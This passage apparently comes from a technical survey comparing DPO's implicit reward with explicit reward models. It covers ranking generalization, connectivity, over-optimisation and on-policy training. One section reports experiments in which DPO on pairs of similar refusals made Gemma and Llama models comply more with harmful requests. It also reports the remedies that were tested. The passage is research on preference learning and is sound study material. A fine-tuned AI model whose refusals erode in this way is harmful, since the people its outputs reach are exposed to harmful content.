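Lin and colleagues ran two more tests with Gemma-2B to separate changes in the prompts from changes in the responses. In one, the model learned from summaries of Reddit posts and ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B models wrote the test responses and GPT-4 chose between them. The explicit model was more accurate in both. Its labels were also better for further training. After two more rounds of DPO on fresh responses, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit model and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

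### How one update changes an unseen response

These experiments establish a gap but not its cause. To look for the cause, Razin and colleagues analyze a single training step in their study of implicit reward models. They hold the network's representations fixed, so training changes only the explicit model's linear head or the implicit model's output vectors.

Let $\eta$ be the step size, $w=\sigma(-m)$ the weight on the training pair, and $\bar h$ the representation of an unseen response together with its prompt. The step changes the explicit reward of that response by

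$$\Delta r = \eta\,w\,\langle \bar h,\; h^+-h^-\rangle.$$

This formula depends on the response only through the network's representation of it. If the network represents "certainly" and "yes" similarly, a training step that raises the reward of "yes" also raises the reward of "certainly".

The formula for the implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses contain. If all responses are one token long, it reduces to the following for a token $z$ after an unseen prompt $\bar x$:

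$$\Delta r = \eta\,w\,\beta^2\langle h_{\bar x},h_x\rangle\Big(\mathbb 1[z=y^+]-\mathbb 1[z=y^-]-\pi_\theta(y^+\mid\bar x)+\pi_\theta(y^-\mid\bar x)\Big).$$

The two indicators are 1 when $z$ is the chosen or the rejected token, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms in the bracket are the same for every token. Any two tokens outside the training pair therefore gain or lose the same amount of reward, so the gap between them does not change.

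Suppose the training pair prefers "yes" to "no", and the model currently gives these words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. In the explicit model, let the representations be $(1,0)$ for "yes", $(-1,0)$ for "no", $(0.8,0.6)$ for "certainly" and $(-0.8,0.6)$ for "nope". Leaving out the common factors, one step changes the rewards as follows:

| Response | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
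| "yes" (chosen) | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| "no" (rejected) | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| "certainly" | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| "nope" | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The explicit model has learned something about "certainly" and "nope". The implicit model has lowered both equally.

In longer responses, every token of the unseen response interacts with every token of the training responses. Take a token $v$ in the chosen response and a token $z$ in the unseen one. The inner product of the representations at their two positions gets the coefficient

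$$\rho=\mathbb 1[z=v]-\pi(z\mid\text{context of }v)-\pi(v\mid\text{context of }z)+\sum_t\pi(t\mid\text{context of }v)\,\pi(t\mid\text{context of }z).$$

If both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "certainly" 0.3, and spread the rest thinly over many words, the sum at the end is about 0.34. For a chosen "yes", the coefficient is then 0.34 if the unseen response also has "yes", −0.16 if it has an unrelated word, and −0.46 if it has "certainly". When the two positions have similar representations, raising "yes" therefore lowers its synonym more than it lowers an unrelated word, because the synonym is also likely in that position. In one-token pairs this extra penalty cancels, since the chosen and rejected tokens share a context.

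### Tokens that training never used

Razin and colleagues prove a theorem for the one-token case. It assumes that representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, and both model types can rank every training pair correctly. Training uses gradient descent with a small enough step size. The test pairs consist of tokens that never occur as responses in the training data.

Both models then drive the training loss to zero. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 50% at every step, counting a tie as half correct. The explicit head turns towards the max-margin direction, and after enough steps the model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly.

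In the implicit model, if a token is never a training response, the gradient for its output vector is zero, so the vector doesn't change during training. The difference in reward between two such tokens depends only on how far their vectors have moved, so it is also zero. The features of a response pair in this model form a table with one row per vocabulary token, where only the rows for the chosen and rejected tokens are filled. A pair of new tokens fills different rows, so its inner product with every training pair is zero. The implicit model also has a max-margin direction, possibly with a wide margin, but that direction contains no information about new tokens.

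The guarantee for the explicit model depends on the network representing the unseen responses well. If it represents them badly, the max-margin direction may rank most of them wrongly, leaving accuracy below 50%. The direction also converges so slowly that the guarantee may not take effect until long after an ordinary training run would end.

The theorem is also compatible with some generalization by implicit models. Im and Li's guarantee for short DPO runs, for example, covers new prompts with familiar response tokens. One-token responses are also the least favourable case for an implicit model, because it scores the token from a representation of the prompt alone, while the explicit head receives a representation of the prompt and response together. In a 200-token response, the implicit score uses representations that include the first 199 tokens.

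### A test with paraphrases

In a first experiment, Razin and colleagues used 120 statements about agreeableness from Anthropic's persona data, 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen responses agreed with the statement ("A truthful reply is yes") and the rejected ones disagreed ("My judgement: never"). They trained explicit and implicit models from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time updating all the weights. They then replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

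| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | test | 1 | 0.019 |

The explicit result fits the theorem. The max-margin direction computed before training ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models.

The implicit models did much worse than guessing, possibly because of how the paraphrases begin. Both paraphrased chosen responses start with "My", and in the training data only rejected responses start with that word. A model that learned to make "My" an unlikely opening would penalise the paraphrases it should prefer. This would be a token-level cue of the kind the theory describes. But the near-zero accuracy would then depend on a handful of hand-written sentences, so it does not show that implicit models generally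 rank paraphrases in the wrong order.

### Chat and mathematics in six models

In their larger experiments, Razin and colleagues trained each of six instruction-tuned models as both types of reward model. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data was either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. Both types ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. To test a change of wording alone, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish.

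| Test set | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
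| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Each test set has 200 pairs, so the sampling error of a single model's accuracy is about three points. The three-point gap on French responses is therefore weak evidence, but the larger gaps are not.

When only the wording changed, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones. They were more accurate in every comparison on both the paraphrased chat responses and the original UltraFeedback test set. Razin and colleagues suggest that ordinary test pairs resemble a token-level shift because they express familiar kinds of content in new words. The gap was widest for the maths-trained models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The explicit models ranked 98.8% of these pairs correctly, while the implicit models did no better than chance, despite their 97.2% accuracy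 on RewardMATH.

When the subject changed, the order often reversed. Implicit models trained on chat ranked RewardBench's mathematics pairs far better than explicit ones did, and implicit models also did better on code, whether they were trained on chat or mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. For models trained on mathematics and tested on chat, "comparable" mostly means that both types failed, since neither reached 50% accuracy.

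The same data show that a wide gap between rewards on a new pair does not imply a correct ranking. Razin and colleagues divided each model's average absolute reward gap on a test set by the standard deviation of its rewards on that set. For the chat-trained explicit models, the result was 1.01 on UltraFeedback, 1.09 on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and 0.41 on its code pairs. These models separated the mathematics responses most widely but ranked them at chance level.

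Earlier results from Lin and colleagues make the implicit reward model's advantage under domain shift look less general. Their Gemma-2B models were also trained on UltraFeedback, but the explicit one scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model led by 73.6% to 62.0%. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Razin and colleagues on 2,000. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though the base models and training settings also differed.

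*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2025, rates out-of-distribution generalization as "Strong" for RLHF and "Weak" for DPO. This comparison is too coarse. For scorers, it holds fairly well when the wording changes, but when the subject changes, which method generalizes better depends on the training data and the target.

### Other explanations for the gap

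Lin and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to generate good responses, whereas an explicit model only has to recognise them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues counts against this, because their implicit models ranked routes accurately but could not generate any correct ones. The graphs had ten vertices, and results were similar with eight and twelve. To prove the accompanying theorem, they multiply the reference model's probability of every correct response by $e^{m/\beta}$ and rescale. Difficulty in generating responses therefore does not have to reduce ranking accuracy, although it might still contribute to the gap in some natural tasks.

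With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues also tested two differences in how the models compute rewards. An explicit model normally uses only the final representation, so they trained one that used the average representation of all response tokens. An implicit model normally subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained one without that subtraction. Neither change altered the pattern of results.

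Another type of scorer asks the language model whether an answer is correct and takes the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It has no linear head, but its reward also depends on the response mainly through a representation. After chat training, it ranked 66.7% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, close to the explicit models' 68.7% and well above the implicit models' 57.9%. This supports the view that the explicit models' advantage comes from scoring a representation of the response rather than its individual tokens.

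### How training comparisons connect to test responses

Even with good representations, a reward model can only learn distinctions that its training pairs contain. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For a class $\mathcal H$ of possible reward functions, it is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g\in\mathcal H}\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\Big[\big((f(x,y)-f(x,y'))-(g(x,y)-g(x,y'))\big)^2\Big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}\,(f-g)}.$$

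The numerator measures how much two reward functions, $f$ and $g$, differ on the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of $f-g$ over test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Connectivity is low when two functions can agree on almost all the training comparisons and still disagree on test responses.

Suppose the training data for a prompt compare only A with B and C with D. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D changes no training margin, but it may reverse the ranking of A and C. If the model can set each reward freely, the connectivity between the two pairs is zero. Adding comparisons between B and C links the pairs.

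For a linear head, connectivity depends on the direction in which the training differences vary least relative to the test responses. Suppose the training differences have a mean square of 1 along one feature and 0.01 along a second, independent feature, while the test responses have a variance of 1 along both. Connectivity is then 0.01. The unseen-token theorem covers the extreme case, in which a new token's output vector can change without affecting any training margin, so the one-token implicit model has zero connectivity.

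Pukdee and colleagues combine connectivity with the margin, by which they mean the gap in the true reward between two test responses. A model ranks a pair correctly if its error in estimating this gap is smaller than the gap itself. For any threshold $k>0$, they show that with high probability

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P\big(\text{true gap}\ge k\big)-\frac{D\cdot\text{complexity}}{k^2\,\lambda}.$$

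Here $D$ is a constant, and the complexity term increases with the richness of $\mathcal H$ and decreases with the number of training pairs. Suppose 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5, and the mean squared error of the estimated gaps is at most 0.01. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds 0.5 in at most $0.01/0.25=4\%$ of pairs, so accuracy is at least 86%. If connectivity falls to a quarter of its original value, the bound on the mean squared error rises to 0.04 and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 74%.

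The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to $\mathcal H$ and that the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions whose log-ratio is the true reward. The second assumption fails, for instance, when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one.

To test the idea on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the heads on UltraFeedback prompts and responses that a strong explicit reward model had relabeled.

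| Training set | Learned reward margin | Connectivity to the test set ($\times10^{-4}$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but leads to higher accuracy than HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, whose comparisons have much lower connectivity to the test set. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and it gives the best accuracy.

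Four datasets are too few to establish a rule with two explanatory factors. UltraFeedback would probably have come first anyway, because its training pairs resemble the test pairs most closely. HH-RLHF has a larger margin and about four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF, yet its accuracy is slightly lower, by an amount within the noise. The table also reports margins for the learned rewards, which grow with the weights, whereas the theorem concerns the true reward.

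Pukdee and colleagues used a synthetic task with 16 items and a known true reward. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was lowest when the rejected responses were almost all very bad or almost all very good. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true rewards were far enough apart.

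### Ranking by raw log-probability

All the accuracies so far come from ranking responses by reward. Chen and colleagues rank by raw log-probability instead, and the results look much worse. Most of the open preference-tuned models they tested, including some trained with RLHF, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four models with about 7 billion parameters scored 40–42%, or 53–54% when Chen and colleagues divided each log-probability by the response's length. The difference suggests that length accounts for part of the low raw accuracy.

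They compare these results with what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of annotators prefers the chosen response, the optimal DPO or RLHF policy ranks the pair correctly when

$$\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac1\beta\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}>0.$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, this corrects any error of up to 13.9 nats in the reference model. For the four models on AlpacaFarm, the median ideal raw accuracy over a range of $\beta$ values was 93–99%.

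Real training runs stop far short of that optimum. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ nats higher than that of the chosen response. DPO reverses the order only when the reward margin reaches $\beta c$, where the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the required loss is 0.47 for $c=5$, 0.13 for $c=20$ and 0.007 for $c=50$. If tokens average one nat of negative log-probability each, a chosen response 50 tokens longer than the rejected one is enough to give $c=50$.

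Chen and colleagues observed this when training Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

They see this as a fundamental flaw in DPO and RLHF, but do not recommend using ranking accuracy to measure model quality. The result is weaker evidence against DPO as a way to train a scorer, because the implicit reward measures only the change from the reference model.

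The difference between ranking by reward and ranking by raw log-probability matters more when the distribution changes. On any pair, the log-probability margin is $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+m/\beta$. If training has left the reward margin near zero because the pair is unfamiliar, ranking by reward is close to guessing, while ranking by raw log-probability repeats the reference model's order. In the unseen-token theorem, for example, accuracy by reward is 50%, but accuracy by raw log-probability stays at the reference model's accuracy. Raw accuracy on a new subject may therefore reflect pretraining more than the learned preference.

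Some evaluations score a DPO-trained model without the reference model that DPO used in training. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models under realistic perturbations, sets the reference model's probability to 1 when that model is unavailable, so the score depends only on the trained model's probability. The variant that Razin and colleagues tested had no reference during training either.

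*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of varied preferences, does subtract the reference model's log-probability. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, scored by its implicit reward, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.9% for the explicit reward model InternLM2-7B-Reward and 70.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The order agrees with the controlled experiments, but these models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reward type.

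## What trained models generate as margins grow

Ranking tests use supplied responses. When a model generates text, it can produce any response, and any dataset of pairs contains only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If training moves probability towards responses outside the pairs, users will see those responses, even though the training loss does not depend on them directly.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

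Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while the quality of its responses declines. Researchers first studied it in RLHF, where the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern under DPO, IPO and SLiC in the Pythia experiments described earlier. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with those in the dataset.

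As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. A formula from earlier work on RLHF fitted the results well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$ and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

Under this formula, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d=e^{a/b}$, so a run that goes 2.7 times as far as the peak, or 7.4 times as far in KL, has lost everything it gained. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, but it returns to its starting value at only twice the peak distance. The data are therefore better evidence that the curve rises and then falls than they are of its exact shape.

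The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest from the reference at the same settings and began to decline almost immediately. Rafailov and colleagues also found that length alone predicted the log-ratios of a model's own summaries better for smaller models and for runs that stayed closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features such as length. A penalty on length changed the curves but did not prevent the decline.

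Pythia models are weak by current standards, but later work found the same rise and fall in stronger ones. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Under DPO, all three models' win rates against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Most of the Pythia runs with a small $\beta$ had peaked far sooner, so how long a model can train before its win rate falls evidently varies a lot.

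Distance from the reference is also a less reliable warning than the Pythia curves suggest, because it also matters which responses gain probability. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reweights DPO's training data and clips the weights. Among the clipping limits it compares, the one with the highest win rate (about 92%, judged by a separate reward model) also produced the highest KL divergence from the reference.

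### Training statistics that miss the decline

The usual training plots do not show when quality starts to fall. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a checkpoint's ranking accuracy by implicit reward and its win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss did not predict win rate any better. Barla and colleagues found that stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not give the best available checkpoint. Like ranking accuracy, validation loss is a poor guide because it depends on responses that the model may hardly ever write.

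The chosen responses' log-probability is more closely related to quality. On held-out summaries in the Pythia experiments, win rates rose as the chosen responses lost probability, then fell as they lost more. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the model must lose some probability on the chosen responses to improve, but the curves show only that the two occurred together. Some loss was to be expected anyway, because the reference model had already learned to imitate those responses.

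### Lower likelihood and more varied text

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the best level of chosen likelihood. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models for up to one epoch with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six hyperparameter values for each loss. They then used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other systems, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

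The best answers came from models that gave the chosen responses an intermediate log-probability. Wide margins did not guarantee good answers, since win probability often fell after about 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO in the runs with very large log-probability margins. Answer length does not explain these results, because it correlated only weakly with the likelihood of the chosen responses, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

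Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of slightly lower likelihood to more diverse outputs. Among models trained with the same loss, those that gave the chosen responses less probability used a wider range of word sequences across prompts. Early in training, this variety coincided with better answers to new prompts, but later it kept increasing while quality fell.

To detect the turning point, they watch the ten most probable next tokens. One warning sign is a fall in the entropy of these tokens, which measures how evenly they share their probability. The other is a fall in their total probability. Suppose only three tokens are plausible at some position, and the chosen response continues with the first:

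| Stage | Chosen token | Second token | Third token | Total | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| More varied | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Entropy has fallen | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Total has fallen | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.58 |

(The entropies are for the three probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one.)

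In the first three rows, the chosen token loses probability throughout, but entropy rises and then falls. The fall means that probability has concentrated on another token. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often changed direction at about the same time as win probability. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising and the total probability of the top ten tokens shrank. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often and may, for example, switch languages mid-answer.

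Falling entropy is a warning only if the chosen responses are also losing probability. Otherwise, the model may just have become more confident in a good continuation. The evidence comes from a single family of models, with a reward model as the judge, so these two signs are better used to decide when to inspect the outputs than as automatic stopping rules.

### Tasks with few correct answers

More variety is useful only if the alternatives are good. Shi and colleagues also tested their models on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better, whether word matching or GPT-4o graded the answers.

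Mathematics should resemble these factual questions more than open-ended chat. When a good chat reply loses probability, another good reply can gain it. A mathematical problem may have several valid solutions, but a single wrong step can invalidate any of them. A 20-step solution is correct 82% of the time if each step is correct with probability 0.99, but only 36% of the time if that probability falls to 0.95. A shift that would only change the wording of a chat reply could therefore eliminate more than half of a model's correct solutions.

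This also limits what one can conclude from the best average likelihood in the experiments. The 433 prompts mix code, reasoning and closed questions with more open requests, and the likelihood that is best across all the prompts may not be best for any one type.

### Training a model to refuse

The most important property of a response to a harmful request is whether it refuses. Razin and colleagues used this clear division to test how likelihood displacement affects generated text. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, to refuse more.

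Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench dataset, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a small reward model chose between them. Razin and colleagues then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, holding out 15% for testing.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
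|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell similarly on test prompts. The models were not trained to be more helpful, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble the earlier example in which OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never" and "Yes" became more likely. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, but the similar chosen refusal also became less likely, and harmful responses became more likely. Breaking ties at random had much the same effect, so the reward model's preferences between refusals did not cause the shift.

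Razin and colleagues also trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two non-refusals. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop is harder to explain for the non-refusal pairs, because if two harmful responses both lose probability, one might expect refusals to gain it. Evidently the similarity of the responses in a pair predicts displacement better than it predicts where the probability goes.

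They then compared three remedies:

- They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, the similarity measure introduced earlier, here adjusted for length. Refusal rates no longer fell and instead rose clearly.
- They trained on all the original pairs but added a supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen response. This also prevented the fall, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.
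- They replaced the models' own pairs with responses from SORRY-Bench that came from a range of models and that human raters had labelled. The chosen responses gained probability, and refusal rates did not fall.

Filtering worked similarly when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so the filter favoured the comparisons most relevant to the task. Selecting those pairs by their labels might have worked nearly as well. None of the runs used a random 5% of the pairs, so some of the benefit may also have come from training on less data.

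### Responses that no pair contains

A comparison of two refusals provides no direct information about how probable a harmful response should be. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this point in their study of sampling quality. If a policy minimises the expected DPO loss, the probability of every response that can occur in the data can be multiplied by the same factor below one, and the freed probability can go to the remaining responses in any way, without changing the loss. Policies 1 and 2 in the earlier toy example differ in this way. Collecting more pairs from the same source does not help, because the result already assumes unlimited data.

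Ordinary training can lead to such policies. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each step of a sequence. The data contained a single pair of sequences, and the network first learned to imitate the chosen one. Further training with DPO, IPO or SLiC made both sequences in the pair less likely, while some sequences outside the pair gained a substantial share of the probability.

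The second stage of RLHF estimates the KL penalty from responses that the model itself generates, so the penalty covers responses outside the dataset. DPO's derivation starts from this penalty, but its loss doesn't include an estimate of it on the model's own responses. In the toy example, Policy 1 and Policy 2 have equal DPO losses, although their KL divergences from the reference are 0.43 and 0.73. Of all the policies with the same margin, the one with the smallest divergence gives A a probability of 0.675.

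Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, derive what each method needs from its data. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model. To guarantee that DPO approaches the optimal policy, they show, one needs *global coverage*, a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy $\pi$ under consideration, every prompt and every response. If those policies include one that always gives a particular response, the reference model must give that response a probability of at least $1/C$. For a 200-token response with a probability of $10^{-60}$, $C$ must be at least $10^{60}$.

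RLHF needs a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This requirement is weaker, but it can still be hard to meet, because a policy with a divergence of about 1 can give a probability of 1% to a response that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the reference. The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they do not imply that a typical DPO run will fail.

Song and colleagues also describe a case where displacement is useful. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good model should give probability to a better response that is not in the data. Shared weights can make this possible because what the model learns from the pair extends to other responses. Song and colleagues show that without shared weights, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of bad responses. Weight sharing also allows the harmful shifts in the refusal experiment.

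### Early comparisons with PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm most often used in the second stage of RLHF. The first comparison of PPO with DPO favoured DPO, although theory suggests that PPO should handle unfamiliar responses better. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model to summarise Reddit posts. PPO won 57% of comparisons with human-written summaries at its best sampling temperature, while DPO won about 61%.

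They then gave both models news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset:

| Method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

GPT-4 was a reasonable judge for the Reddit summaries. When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another (67% and 65% of the time). But the transfer test used one new dataset and one implementation of PPO, and Rafailov and colleagues called its results initial evidence. They also asked whether a slight late decline in one of their dialogue runs was over-optimisation, which the later Pythia experiments make plausible.

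Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that PPO had done poorly in academic tests because it needs careful tuning, including large batches, normalised advantages (estimates of how much better a response is than expected) and a slowly updated reference model. With these changes, PPO beat the alternatives in all their tests, from dialogue to programming. On competitive programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for the larger AlphaCode model.

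In a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the data did not cover it. The explicit reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but the KL penalty on PPO's own samples limited the effect of these errors.

They also prove that every policy PPO can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise it cannot be reached by PPO. Their example resembles the earlier toy example, except that the reference model gives the third response a probability of 0. A policy that gives this response a probability of 0.9 can minimise the DPO loss, but PPO could never produce it because its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. A real language model never gives a response a probability of zero, so the example shows that the loss permits such a policy, not that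 training produces one. Song and colleagues object that such examples also require deterministic labels and unlimited errors in the learned reward, and they prove that DPO can fail without either.

The two sets of experiments differ in their models, tasks and tuning of PPO, so they do not show which method generalizes better. Xu and colleagues report a narrower but more useful finding, that DPO itself improved on a safety dataset when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the responses in the preference pairs.

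### What fresh samples change

On-policy training reduces this mismatch by repeatedly sampling new pairs from the current model, having an annotator label them and training on the result. If the model starts to write a bad response often, that response will appear in the next batch, where the annotator can reject it. Good but rare responses also become easier to learn from. A response with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one pair in 500, but once training has raised its probability to 5%, it appears in about one in ten.

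Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this process can speed up learning considerably. Let $C$ measure how poorly the initial samples cover the target policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the allowed error in the learned weights. Up to constants and factors that depend on the dimension, the number of pairs needed is

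$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for pairs from the initial model},\qquad C\,\ln\frac1\varepsilon\ \text{for pairs from each current model}.$$

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many pairs sampled from the initial model, but only twice as many on-policy pairs. On-policy sampling needs fewer additional pairs because each round moves the policy into a smaller region around the target, where its samples are more informative and the next error is smaller.

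The proof assumes a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its weights apart from the normalising term, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each batch must be large enough to overcome the poor coverage at the start. If the model almost never produces a good response, sampling from it again will not help. In experiments on alignment tasks, on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version and improved steadily from round to round. An annotator with a consistent bias could still skew the model's training in every round, and according to the paper, repeated training on the same AI annotator's labels can lead to overfitting.

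The refusal experiment shows that sampling from the model once is not enough. Its pairs came from the initial models, but most compared two refusals. Training on these pairs made the models less safe, while training on human-labelled pairs from other models did not. A second round would probably have contained many more pairs with one refusal and one harmful response, because after the first round the models complied with harmful requests far more often. Those pairs could have corrected the error, but only after the first round had done its damage.

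### A guarantee without fresh samples

Barla and colleagues ask what one can guarantee from a fixed dataset when the distribution of its responses is unknown, as is common. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, came from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. Earlier variants of DPO have guarantees against over-optimisation, but these require knowing the response distribution or a policy close to it.

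For a single prompt, their measure of how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^\pi=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y)},$$

where a lower value means better coverage. Suppose three responses make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the data. A policy that always gives the most common response has $C^\pi=1/0.6\approx1.7$, while one that always gives the rarest has $C^\pi=100$. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst value over all policies, here 100. If the common response is a good one, a guarantee that depends only on the value 1.7 is far more useful.

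Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), obtains such a guarantee. It divides the pairs among several models and trains each with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability that any of the models gives a response, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The following example leaves out the correction:

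| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

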